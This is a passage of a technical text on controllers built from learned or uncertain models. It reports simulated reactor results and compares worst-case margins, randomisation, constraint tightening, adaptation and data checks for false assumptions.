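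Extra data do not help, because the program can always find such weights. Penalising large weights helps less as the recording gets longer, because the program can then get the same effect from many small weights. Zeng and colleagues prove that the penalised gain also tends to zero. The problem does not affect formulations that reproduce the model-based certainty-equivalent gain, such as the covariance form described earlier.

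### Results with learned nonlinear models

Tan and colleagues control a simulated polymerisation reactor over two-hour batches, with the temperature constrained to within 2°C of its target. They fit Gaussian processes to one initial batch, run the controller, add the new measurements and repeat. The planner minimises the expected squared tracking error, which penalises uncertain plans. After four batches, the tracking error was 83 per cent lower than in the initial batch. In a second task, where the goal was to maximise output, the final product mass was 17 times the initial figure by the eighth batch.

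Those ratios depend on how poor the initial batch was, so the more informative result is that both controllers ended up performing about as well as one that used the reactor's full model. Repeating batches also counters exploitation of model errors. If a plan takes advantage of an error, the next batch supplies data exactly where the model was wrong, provided the plant survives that batch.

Li and Lee (2026) combine reinforcement learning with predictive control. They apply the penalty κ times the standard deviation to a learned estimate of the cost beyond the planning horizon. They also run each new controller and reject it if its average tracking error rises. In a simulated chemical reactor, the sum of squared errors was 80.5 per cent lower, on average over five random seeds, than with a short-horizon controller that had no such estimate. This figure combines the benefits of the estimate,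 the penalty and the rejection step.

Both plants were simulations. Tan and colleagues included noisy sensors and scarce data, but their reactor's dynamics and noise distribution did not change between batches. Other groups have run Gaussian-process predictive controllers on several types of robot. Dubied and colleagues cite that work as an empirical success but add that such methods largely lack guarantees that the system will satisfy its constraints.

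### What each response can cover

A worst-case design can include a margin that does not shrink as the data grow. In the noisy-sensor example, designing for the estimate plus 0.08 gives a stable loop with a coefficient of 0.90, however long the recording. If the sensor is perfect and the estimate exact, the same margin raises the cost from 112 to 175. A margin for delays or other omitted dynamics also permanently raises the cost, and the designer has to choose its size from engineering knowledge because Σ contains no information about how large it should be.

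Wide randomisation is the average-case counterpart. It is more flexible, because a simulator can include delays, friction and sensor noise as well as uncertain parameters. However, it protects only against effects included in the simulator or similar ones.

Constraint tightening keeps the planned trajectory away from its limits by a margin that depends on the predicted uncertainty. If the limit is 2°C above the target and the predicted standard deviation is 0.5°C, the plan can go at most 1.18°C above the target to keep the risk of exceeding the limit to 5 per cent. If the true standard deviation is 1°C, the risk at 1.18°C is 21 per cent. Schoellig and colleagues also describe a version for linear models that treats all model error as a bounded disturbance. This covers errors that change over time, provided the bound is large enough and the state stays within the range used to calculate it.

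Online adaptation works best with certainty equivalence because refitting takes little computation. Adaptation handles slow drift and corrects errors in regions the controller visits. Refitting does not remove the bias caused by a noisy sensor, and the plant has to remain safe while the controller learns.

A false assumption can often be detected in the recorded data. In the sensor example, successive residuals have a correlation of about −0.21 instead of a value close to zero. With 1,000 transitions, that difference is more than six standard deviations, so a routine test would detect the problem before the worst-case design becomes unsafe. In the cubic example, separate fits to small and large states would give different slopes. For the worn plant, an estimate from new data alone would differ from the old one by three standard deviations after about 45 steps, well before the pooled estimate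 recovers. These checks need data from the conditions in which the controller will operate, and the check for drift has to continue for as long as the plant runs.
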